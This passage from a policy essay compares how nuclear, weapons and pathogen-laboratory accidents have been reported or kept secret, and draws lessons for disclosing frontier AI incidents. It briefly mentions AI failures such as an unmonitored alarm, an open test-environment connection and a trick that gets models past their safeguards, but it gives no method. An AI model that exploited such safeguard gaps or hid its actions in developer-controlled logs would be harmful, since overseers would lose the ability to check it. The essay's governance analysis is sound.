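The VEP covers information the government holds, so it would not have applied to most of the 2026 incidents, whose records belonged to companies. It also deals almost entirely with details that attackers could exploit. The charter excludes misconfigured systems, and a test environment with an open internet connection or an alarm sent to an unread mailbox seems closer to a misconfiguration than to a software flaw. Even when the board votes to disclose a flaw, the disclosure goes to the software's maker, and the public may never learn that the government was involved.

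Parts of the procedure would still be useful if an agency held findings about a dangerous model. Each decision has a deadline. Agencies that want the problem fixed can vote against those that want to keep it secret, and the board has to reconsider every refusal to disclose a year later. A year is too long for AI, but requiring a second review makes sense. Even the poor annual count gives outsiders more information than they have about any classified AI finding.

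As Shevlane and Dafoe warned, the comparison with software flaws fails when it comes to repairs. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter, but may not be able to show that the dangerous behaviour has gone, so officials who waited for a complete fix before publishing might never publish. They may also need to tell more than one developer. A way around one model's safeguards sometimes works on competitors' models, and Irregular's naming mistake affected several developers. The board's power to warn selected organisations would help if officials knew which ones to select.

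Many AI findings have no intelligence use. Keeping the unread mailbox secret gives an agency no advantage over a foreign government, and the charter doesn't list embarrassment to the developer as a reason to withhold. For findings like that, the VEP's reasoning favors disclosure almost every time. One exception is a trick that makes an American model ignore its safeguards, because it might also work on a Chinese model. The NSA could want to keep such a trick secret for the same reasons it wanted to keep EternalBlue secret.

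Rediscovery also works differently, because a model can repeat a failure without anyone looking for it. Developers run the same model many thousands of times, so rediscovery depends more on the number of runs than on the number of years. Irregular reported an upper limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs for its simulations. If a failure occurred at that rate and each run were independent, the same formula gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 runs, even if the original finding were kept secret.

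## What have open and secret accident reporting done for nuclear safety?

Reactors of the same design can fail in the same way, as can copies of an AI model, so staff at one plant need to know what went wrong at others. American regulators publish most of what they learn about safety problems at civil reactors. The companies that run those reactors also exchange franker, confidential reports. In the Soviet Union, engineers sometimes never learned what had caused a serious accident at another reactor of the same type as theirs.

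### What American regulators publish

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civil reactors in the United States. When a plant has an emergency or a safety problem, its owner must notify the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on how serious it is. The NRC posts these notices online every working day, as Lochbaum explained in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2* (2013), so anyone can learn the basic facts within days. The NRC's *Event Notification Reports* archive goes back to 1999.

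The plant's owner reports the causes later. The federal rule *Licensee event report system* (eCFR) gives the owner 60 days after discovering an event to send the NRC a written report. The report must give the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, and describe what the owner has done to prevent a repeat. It must also be clear to a reader who knows reactors but isn't familiar with that plant. The public can search these reports, along with many of the NRC's own inspection reports, through the NRC's page *Reports Associated with Events*.

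This duty requires an owner to report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody was hurt or needed the system at the time. Under a similar rule, the developer in the freight company case would have had two months to explain the unread mailbox and say what it had changed. California's SB 53 probably would not have required a report.

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC described the cracks publicly, and in August it asked the operators of all similar reactors about the condition of their tubes. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded the NRC to let the plant keep running until February 2002 instead of shutting down for an inspection by the end of December. Workers then found that leaking coolant had eaten a football-sized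 hole through the thick steel of the lid, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

Open reporting only just worked here. The finding from Oconee led to the discovery at Davis-Besse before anything burst. But publishing the finding did not get anyone to inspect promptly, and Davis-Besse's owner had misled the NRC about its earlier inspections. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

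### How security findings disappeared

The NRC does not publish Safeguards Information, which the Atomic Energy Act protects. This unclassified information covers how plants guard against theft and sabotage, including security plans, alarm layouts, the size and weapons of the guard force, and the location of vital equipment. The Act requires the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions necessary, and to protect information only if its release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage, according to NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008). The protection applies even to documents that a private company wrote and keeps in its own files, but no comparable law protects exploitable details held by an AI developer.

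For many years the NRC kept Safeguards Information secret and published most of its other security findings. That changed after the attacks of September 2001.

| Period | What the public could see about security inspections |
|---|---|
| Before September 2001 | Most findings, violations and ratings for each plant |
| After the attacks | Nothing while the NRC's website was offline; then the findings again, once staff had reviewed them |
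| From August 2004 | No findings or ratings for any plant |
| From May 2006 | The cover letter of each inspection report, and yearly national totals |

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), an advocacy group, pointed out that NRC staff had twice examined the published summaries and concluded that they posed no undue risk. The group said it was still unclear why the commissioners had overruled the staff. The wording of the rules partly explains the decision. In 2002 the NRC withheld information that would give a terrorist a clear and significant benefit, but in 2004 the commissioners lowered the threshold to information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to one. Almost any fact about a power plant could be useful to someone planning an attack, so staff had little reason to publish anything under the new test.

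The cover letters restored very little public information. When the NRC announced them in 2006, it said each letter would state whether inspectors had found a security problem and, if so, that the plant had corrected or compensated for it, but not what the problem was. The yearly totals also gave little detail. For 2006, the NRC reported 298 security inspections at nuclear plants and 73 findings, rating 67 of them as very low significance and six as low to moderate. *Public Comment* (2008), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), objected that the yearly report did not name the plants. Someone living near Indian Point, north of New York City, could not tell whether any of the problems were there.

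From 2005, the NRC promptly told police and emergency agencies when a plant's security performance changed, because they would have to respond to an attack. It could probably have told the public more too, because naming a plant and describing a weak point in general terms would give an attacker little help once the plant had repaired it.

The secrecy also spread from security to safety in 2004, when the NRC began withholding all inspection findings about certain nuclear fuel factories, including findings that had nothing to do with guards or alarms. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at one of them, in Erwin, Tennessee. If enough of it had collected in one place, it could have started a chain reaction and killed a worker. The public did not find out until 2007, when the NRC described the leak in a report to Congress. Later that year the commissioners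 told staff to remove the sensitive parts from many of the withheld safety documents and release the rest. The staff finished in 2008.

Parts of this system may soon change again. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists changes that the NRC proposed in September, including fewer routine reports and new requirements for reporting non-emergency events. NRC staff also want to cut the annual inspection hours for mock attacks, which test a plant's guards, from 287 to between 149 and 170, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (ANS). Less testing would probably produce fewer findings for anyone to read, regardless of the publication rules.

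### A lesson lost without any secrecy

An even more important warning had come from Davis-Besse 25 years before workers found the hole in its lid. On September 24, 1977, a valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape as steam. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had plenty of water, so they turned off the emergency cooling pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and it suffered no damage.

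The owner reported the event to the NRC. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could leave the nuclear fuel uncovered. He urged the company to send operators new instructions. Another department had doubts about his proposal that nobody resolved, and the company did not send the instructions.

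On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open on a Babcock & Wilcox reactor running at nearly full power at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

Nobody had classified the lesson from Davis-Besse. Dunn's memo was internal, but the company was free to warn its customers. NRC staff also looked into the event but did not alert other plants to the operators' mistake. The people who understood the danger had no reliable way to make others act on it. OpenAI similarly missed its own warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

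### Candour in exchange for secrecy

The companies that ran American reactors responded to the Three Mile Island accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Every nuclear power plant operator in the country is a member. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect its members' plants, and it collects, analyses and circulates reports of significant events. The D.C. Circuit (1987), a federal appeals court, quoted the NRC's description of this as "self-regulation by peer review".

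INPO asks plant employees for candid comments on what went wrong, including their colleagues' mistakes. In return, it promises to keep the resulting reports within the industry. It also gives copies to the NRC, on the understanding that the agency will not share them without INPO's consent. Other operators and the regulator therefore learn the causes, while the public relies on the plant owner's official report of the event.

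A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, challenged this bargain in 1984 by requesting some of the reports under FOIA. The NRC refused, citing exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. Courts at the time let an agency withhold a company's information if releasing it would probably make such information harder to obtain in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

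INPO and the NRC argued that publication would make the reports less candid and so less useful. Judges on the appeals court twice found that the evidence did not satisfy the test, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The full court then reheard the case and changed the test. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (D.C. Circuit, 1992), it ruled seven to four that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily make it public. INPO's reports qualified, even though the NRC had the power to demand such information.

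The court did not establish that candour depends on secrecy, though the claim may be true and people sometimes cite INPO as proof of it. INPO won under a rule that no longer required it to show that publication would damage its reports.

The Supreme Court replaced this test in 2019, in a case about supermarket sales data. Information is now confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* says the decision overturned more than 40 years of precedent. The decision makes secrecy easier to defend because a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, even if the law required it to file the report. An AI developer that gave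 the government an incident report under a promise of confidentiality would have a strong claim to keep it from FOIA requesters.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors have become much safer since 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which are common enough to count reliably, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to one or fewer by the late 1990s. The meltdown record is weaker evidence because one accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. American reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 500 years when the core at Three Mile Island melted, and they have since run for more than 4,000 years without another core melting. If the risk had stayed at one meltdown in 500 reactor-years, about eight more would have been expected, and the chance of having none would be e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. If the true risk in 1979 was a quarter as high, the chance of none since then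 would be about 14% even without any improvement.

It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules, and operators got better training and control rooms. These changes happened at the same plants and in the same years as INPO's work, and no reactors were outside INPO for comparison.

The best account of INPO's influence is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them, which gave each company a reason to care how its peers behaved. But the book also shows how weak private pressure could be. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the problem fixed. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping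 on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. Confidential criticism seems to have become much more effective once a regulator had acted in public.

INPO's inspections did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Because INPO keeps its plant evaluations private, outsiders cannot check how often its inspectors miss serious problems. INPO has probably improved safety, but most likely as a supplement to a strong regulator and public reports.

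### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine during a safety test. Bodanski (2004) lists 31 prompt deaths and about 30,000 possible deaths from cancer, an estimate based on the assumption that risk is proportional to radiation dose, even at very low doses. Earlier events at other plants had revealed the main weaknesses in the reactor's RBMK design.

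An RBMK is cooled by water that boils as it passes through the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than steam does, and neutrons keep the chain reaction going. Under some conditions, extra steam therefore speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat and still more steam. Operators slow the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing control rods into the core.

An accident in 1975 at an RBMK near Leningrad indicated that this feedback could damage a reactor. The authorities then set a minimum number of control rods, or their equivalent, that had to remain in the core. According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue with fewer than 26 and had to shut down with fewer than 15. But staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power even across a very large core. They did not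 know that the feedback from steam became far more dangerous when most of the rods were out.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually called INSAG-7, confirms this. The report, by a group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident, because the organisations running the plants did not exchange such information. On the night of the explosion, the operators let the margin fall below the minimum. They probably did not know its exact value, since the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Nobody can be sure that they would have stopped the test if they had known what the rule was for. But they had been given the rule without the finding that explained it, so they had no way to judge how dangerous it was to break.

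The other warning, which spread further, came from tests in 1983 at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania, where engineers found that the emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached beneath it. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons at the bottom of the core. Chornobyl NPP's web page *Reasons and scale of the accident* reports that engineers recorded the same effect that December while testing Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

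According to the IAEA report, the chief design engineer told the other plants about this finding and said that he would correct the design. He did not, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. They occurred in 1986, when the operators began the shutdown with nearly all the rods out. Lowering the rods was probably a decisive factor in destroying the reactor.

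Secrecy may explain only part of this. The experts blamed poor communication, a weak regulator and a poor attitude to safety throughout the Soviet industry, and did not mention classification in their conclusions. A blog post, *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, claims that Soviet power reactors had at least 13 serious accidents before Chernobyl, and that officials kept them as state secrets even from managers and operators. The source is weak, but the claim fits what happened after Leningrad. Secrecy does not explain why people who had been told about the control rods did nothing for more than two years.

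Soviet officials also withheld information from foreign experts. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and left out the flaw in the control rods. The international advisory group accepted their account as plausible. Western analysts then suggested that the rods might have played a part, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The group did not publish its corrected findings until 1992. It concluded that several of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule, although it still severely criticised some of their decisions. Outside reviewers of an AI incident could make the same mistake if the developer chooses which records they see.

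### Weapons accidents

Governments have kept findings about nuclear weapons accidents secret for much longer, partly because so much information about the weapons is Restricted Data. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Newspapers reported the crash immediately. In 1969, Parker Jones, a safety specialist at the weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded in a secret memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through FOIA, and the *Guardian* published it in September 2013, 52 years after the crash.

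The switch's design may have needed to stay secret, but it is hard to see how an enemy could have used the conclusion that the other safety devices had failed. The physicist Ralph Lapp made a similar claim in 1962, but the public had no official document to confirm it. Bombers kept flying routine patrols with nuclear weapons on board until 1968, and publishing the conclusion would have given Americans living under their routes a better idea of the risk. Even the factories that made the weapons had no independent federal safety board until Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988.

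### How far do reactors resemble AI models?

These arrangements differ most clearly in who received the causal findings. After Oconee, every operator, the regulator and the public could read them. INPO gives them to operators and the regulator. The staff at Chernobyl got a rule from Leningrad but not the reason for it. Operators need causal findings most because they can prevent the next accident. But Ignalina shows that sending them a finding is not enough. Someone must also check that they have acted on it, and publication lets people outside the industry do some of this.

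Copies of one AI model are even more alike than reactors of one design, because the copies start out identical while the reactors differ in staff, maintenance and wear. A finding about one copy is therefore likely to apply to the rest, although they may be running with different tools and safeguards. A developer that hosts the model can also correct every copy within hours, whereas rebuilding control rods takes months. The developer can't correct copies that people have downloaded to their own computers.

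Models from different developers have less in common, so a flaw in one company's model may not exist in another's. But the people and systems around the models, including shared evaluators and software, can still fail in the same way. Findings about monitoring, test environments and staff decisions should therefore be the most useful to other developers, and they usually contain less exploitable detail than findings about the model itself.

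Publishing why an AI incident happened can be more dangerous than publishing why a reactor accident happened. Someone who reads why a model's safeguards failed may be able to try the same thing at home within minutes, while someone who reads about a faulty valve still has to get into a power station to exploit it.

An INPO for AI would also have to persuade competitors to admit mistakes to each other. The original largely avoided this problem because most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so they did not usually lose customers by admitting a mistake to another operator. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and researchers. They have some shared interest in preventing accidents, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on them all, but each could also gain from a rival's embarrassment.

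The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement resembles INPO's exchange of reports, but it covers only six companies, and INPO has more ways to make its members take part. INPO inspects their plants, the industry's insurer has used INPO's ratings in setting premiums, and the NRC can shut down a plant that ignores a serious problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear industry's, and sketched a certification scheme that AI developers would run themselves. It rated the likelihood of compliance as medium-low, because joining would be voluntary and the main penalty for staying out would be damage to a company's reputation.

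## How are laboratory accidents with dangerous pathogens reported?

American laboratories report accidents with dangerous pathogens through two federal systems. One publishes yearly totals but keeps individual reports secret by law. Anyone can request reports from the other. Whether the public can read about a needle injury therefore depends on which pathogen was in the syringe and whether it had been genetically engineered.

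### Two systems with different rules

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program, and a laboratory must tell them immediately about any theft, loss or release. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for some material. A release can be an escape from containment, a bite from an infected animal or a torn glove that exposes one worker.

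The Bioterrorism Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the 2001 anthrax letters, forbids the agencies to disclose these reports under FOIA. FOIA's Exemption 3 therefore applies, even to a report that would not help a terrorist. The agencies must tell Congress each year how many reports they received and of what kind, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021).

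Security is a good reason to hide which buildings hold anthrax and how they are guarded, but a much weaker reason to hide an old report about a torn glove, especially if the laboratory's scientists have published papers on the same pathogen.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, runs the other system. Its guidelines cover genetic engineering research at institutions it supports. These institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days, and certain exposures immediately. The public can obtain these reports through FOIA, according to a comparison table that NIH (2026) published in August. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, has posted more than 1,000 pages of them. The pages include NIH's replies, so readers can also see how the agency judged each response. In one exchange from 2020, an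 NIH analyst told the Mayo Clinic that no further information about an incident was required.

A requester still has to know to ask, and then wait. Laboratories may not have to report an accident to either system if it involves a natural pathogen that is not a select agent.

### What a yearly total can tell a reader

For 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. The report, published in September 2025, was still the newest on the programme's list of annual reports in July 2026.

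Someone who sees the number 273 might imagine high-security laboratories leaking several times a week. The breakdown gives a different picture:

| Releases in 2024 | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 83 | 190 |
| People given medical monitoring or treatment | 69 | 876 |

Most of the unregistered laboratories test samples from patients or animals, and their staff may learn that a sample contains a select agent only after handling it on an open bench. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 93% of the people who needed medical attention. In one of the nine losses, the laboratory recovered the material. The other eight resulted from poor record-keeping.

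Changes between years are harder to interpret. A government report that Judicial Watch obtained counted 193 releases in 2018, of which 127 came from unregistered laboratories. Most of the increase by 2024 therefore came from unregistered laboratories too. But it is impossible to tell from the totals whether their staff became more careless, became more willing to report, or received more infected samples. In an early report to Congress, HHS and USDA, the two departments responsible, counted only 83 thefts, losses and releases in the almost four years from February 2003. Laboratories are unlikely to have become more than ten times as dangerous by 2024, so better reporting probably explains much of the difference.

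The 2024 report does not name the laboratory or the pathogen for any release. It gives examples of causes, such as equipment failure, but not how often each occurred. Readers can't tell whether six accidents happened at six universities or at one, and a safety officer can't learn which equipment failed.

The programme's safety record also depends on which pathogens count as select agents. The programme states that, since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died in 2009 after catching a weakened strain of plague in his laboratory. Regulators had excluded that strain from the rules because it was supposed to be harmless, so the programme's statement is true even though it does not count his death.

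### Who found the problems

In August 2014, *USA Today* reported from government records that laboratories had notified regulators of more than 1,100 incidents with select agents between 2008 and 2012. A larger investigation led by the reporter Alison Young followed in May 2015. Her team had asked universities for accident reports and biosafety committee minutes, often under state public-records laws, which the federal secrecy rule does not override. The team found that more than 100 laboratories had faced federal enforcement or special monitoring since 2003, but regulators would not name them.

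The Federal Select Agent Program issued its first public annual report in June 2016. The report counted 199 incidents in 2015 that might have exposed workers, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents*. The newspaper's work probably helped bring about the report, though White House reviews after the 2014 accidents had also called for more openness.

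The CDC had caused one of those accidents itself. In June 2014, one of its laboratories in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less secure rooms, wrongly believing the bacteria were dead. Staff discovered the mistake about a week later, largely by chance, when they were about to throw away old test plates and saw bacteria growing on them. Dozens of employees took antibiotics, and nobody fell ill. The CDC closed the laboratory, stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories and, within a month, published a report on the causes. The scientists had used an unproven method, and no supervisor had reviewed a written plan for the work.

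The same report disclosed that a CDC influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to the Department of Agriculture. The recipients noticed the contamination in May. CDC staff knew about it for about six weeks before the agency's director heard in July, a failure much like OpenAI's before the Hugging Face breach.

In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to contain only dead bacteria. The sample had come from the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Investigators found that Dugway had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, and that it had reached nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and several other countries. Dugway had tested its samples, but the tests were too weak to detect the surviving bacteria. The Army suspended work at its laboratories, reorganised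 its biosafety oversight and published an investigation that named officers for possible discipline.

In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Federal Select Agent Program knew of ten cases of this kind of mistake between 2003 and 2015, and that GAO had found 11 more. The reporting form had no question about whether an attempt to kill a pathogen had failed, so the programme could not reliably count such failures even in reports it already held. New federal rules in 2017 required laboratories to prove that their methods worked and to keep records. GAO also warned that year that the programme was not fully independent, since the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of the laboratories they regulate.

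GAO has continued to find gaps. In October 2026, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* called for action on biosecurity risks in the way federal agencies dispose of used laboratory equipment.

Routine federal inspections uncovered neither the CDC's anthrax mistake nor Dugway's. Chance and a customer's own test did.

### Sverdlovsk and the story about the meat

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. Soviet doctors repeated the meat explanation to American audiences as late as 1988, and some Western scientists found it plausible.

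President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible but gave no details. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. Their evidence, published in 1993, showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria rather than eaten them in contaminated meat.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier thought the official explanation plausible, led a team that settled the question in *Science* in November 1994. They interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed the wind had blown in that direction on April 2, shortly before people fell ill.

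This established what had happened and where the anthrax came from, but not why it escaped. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, which the next shift missed because nobody had entered it in the logbook. He was repeating what he had heard, and the Russian government has never published an investigation. If he was right, a missed message between shifts caused the leak. Keeping that secret protected a weapons programme that violated an international treaty, not a technique an enemy could use.

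### Removing the methods from a paper

The dispute over H5N1 research in 2011 and 2012 involved the best-known attempt to publish a dangerous finding with the dangerous part removed. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH money, separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

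On December 20, 2011, the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wanted the authors to publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, the board treated the details as a data hazard and accepted that the idea was already public. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September.

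The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. These included people monitoring bird flu in countries such as Indonesia and Egypt, who wanted to know which changes in the virus to watch for. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, hold the details securely and stop recipients from passing them on. American export rules made this harder. They largely exempt openly published research, but the removed section would not have been published, so it could have needed a licence before going to a foreign laboratory. The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*.

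Experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reconsidered in March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

The board had other reasons to change its mind. The revised papers showed that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many had feared, and members heard more about the benefits for surveillance. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. So the reversal does not prove that the original request was wrong. But the board had recommended restricted access before anyone knew how to provide it. When that failed, the board had to choose between publishing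 everything and keeping the details from people trying to detect a pandemic.

### The 2025 order and NIH's draft rules

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research. A 2024 policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or better at spreading. It ended federal funding for such research in countries like China and told officials to suspend federally funded work elsewhere until they had written a new policy.

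The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) contained no rule about reporting accidents, though it called for a public source of information about research projects, including those officials had stopped.

Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) reported that the new policy was due within 120 days but came out almost 11 months late, on July 28, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) leaves the select agent rules unchanged. Scientists who realise that their work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. The public gets a yearly report on a new review body's recommendations, with anything that might compromise security left out. This is less than the project-by-project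 information the order had called for. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November.

The bigger change to accident reporting may come from NIH, which began a separate review of its biosafety rules in September 2025. It had already told institutions to post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held from June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing its guidelines altogether:

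| | Current NIH guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Genetic engineering | Laboratory research with any biohazard that could affect human health |
| Deadline for serious accidents | 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures | Notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days |
| Who can read a report | Anyone who requests it through FOIA | Anyone, on the institution's website, for at least five years |
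| Format | Any | A standard form, including the root cause and the fix |

Institutions would also have to post reports of minor accidents, even those they don't have to send to NIH. Under NIH's draft form, they would write in plain language, give job titles but not names, except for the scientist in charge, and leave out building names and room numbers. They could remove trade secrets and details that would directly compromise security, but not facts that are already public, such as the name of a select agent that the laboratory has written about in its papers.

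A university might therefore have to post a report about an anthrax accident that the CDC is forbidden to release. This would be legal because the 2002 Act restricts federal agencies, not the laboratories. It is less clear how the two systems would work together, since the draft also lets research covered by another agency's rules proceed under that agency's oversight.

The CITI Program (2026), a research training provider, explains that a new national centre would collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses, remove identifying details and analyse the reports. NIH would not use them to punish anyone if no pathogen had reached the environment or infected a worker. This system resembles NASA's for pilots and would run alongside public reports of actual accidents.

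The draft rules would scatter reports over hundreds of websites and let each institution do its own redacting, even though institutions have an interest in removing too much. The comment period closed on October 19, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so not before April 2027.

### What AI regulators could borrow

NIH's form would suit many AI incidents with few changes. A developer that completed it for the freight company case would have to explain the unread mailbox and how it had responded, but could leave out the exact flaw. Enforcing the form's use would be harder, because universities follow NIH's rules to get its funding, while frontier developers do not depend on federal research grants. Congress or a state would probably have to require it by law.

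California, New York and Illinois plan to publish aggregated reports on AI incidents, and they could easily repeat the Federal Select Agent Program's mistakes. A useful total would separate incidents in tests from those in products and show how many had the same cause. Officials have to ask for those details on the form before the reports arrive. California's form is short, so later readers may be unable to count, for example, how often a test environment had an open internet connection.

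A recipient discovered Dugway's live anthrax by testing what it had received. Companies that buy AI models and outside evaluators could find problems the same way, if they have a way to tell other users what they find. Regulators should not be the only check, particularly when they run their own tests. Britain's AISI had an incident during its own testing in July 2026, as the CDC did with anthrax.

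Partial publication should be easier for AI than it was for H5N1. The methods in the flu papers would have stayed dangerous indefinitely, because people can't quickly be made immune, and they were also the part that other scientists most wanted. The exploitable details of an AI incident are usually less useful to other developers, and to attackers once the flaw is fixed. But some developers will need those details to check their own systems. A smaller developer outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, or a hospital running the same software, would lack the details it needed, as the flu laboratories in Indonesia did, unless someone arranged access beforehand.

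Meselson's team could disprove the Soviet explanation because the wind had produced a pattern of deaths that officials could not erase. If an AI agent never leaves its developer's network, the evidence of what it did is in logs that the developer controls, so a false explanation could last much longer than 15 years.

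## Can reviewers with security clearances stand in for the public?

When a developer or an agency holds all the evidence about an incident, outsiders can check its account only if someone independent has seen that evidence. A cleared independent reviewer is a person or body that has access to classified material and does not answer to the agency or company under review. In the freight company case, such a reviewer would read all forty pages, including the exact flaw in the software, and could then confirm to the public that the alarm went to an unread mailbox and that the developer had fixed the problem. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an online forum post, proposes a similar split, with short updates for the public and much more detail for independent evaluators.

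The public would be relying on the reviewer's judgement instead of its own, so the terms of the job matter a great deal. It probably works only if five conditions hold:

1. Reviewers can read every relevant record and question staff, and the reviewed body does not choose what they see.
2. The reviewed body does not appoint them or control their budget.
3. They know enough about the technology to recognise a bad explanation.
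4. They can publish their conclusions, and officials can remove only real secrets.
5. Nobody can dismiss them for what they publish.

METR brought skilled reviewers to the Hugging Face breach and published its findings, but its access was limited because OpenAI decided which week the reviewers could study. Governments have tried more formal reviews of this kind in other fields.

### Inspecting nuclear weapons sites

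The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, where much of the work is secret. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. According to DNFSB, they must be US citizens and respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. GAO reported that the board has inspectors stationed at half of the department's ten active defence nuclear sites.

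The board cannot give orders. The department may reject its recommendations but has to answer them publicly, as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* explains. This can be enough to bring about safety improvements. In October 2009, the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline radiation dose. The department accepted the recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and began strengthening the building.

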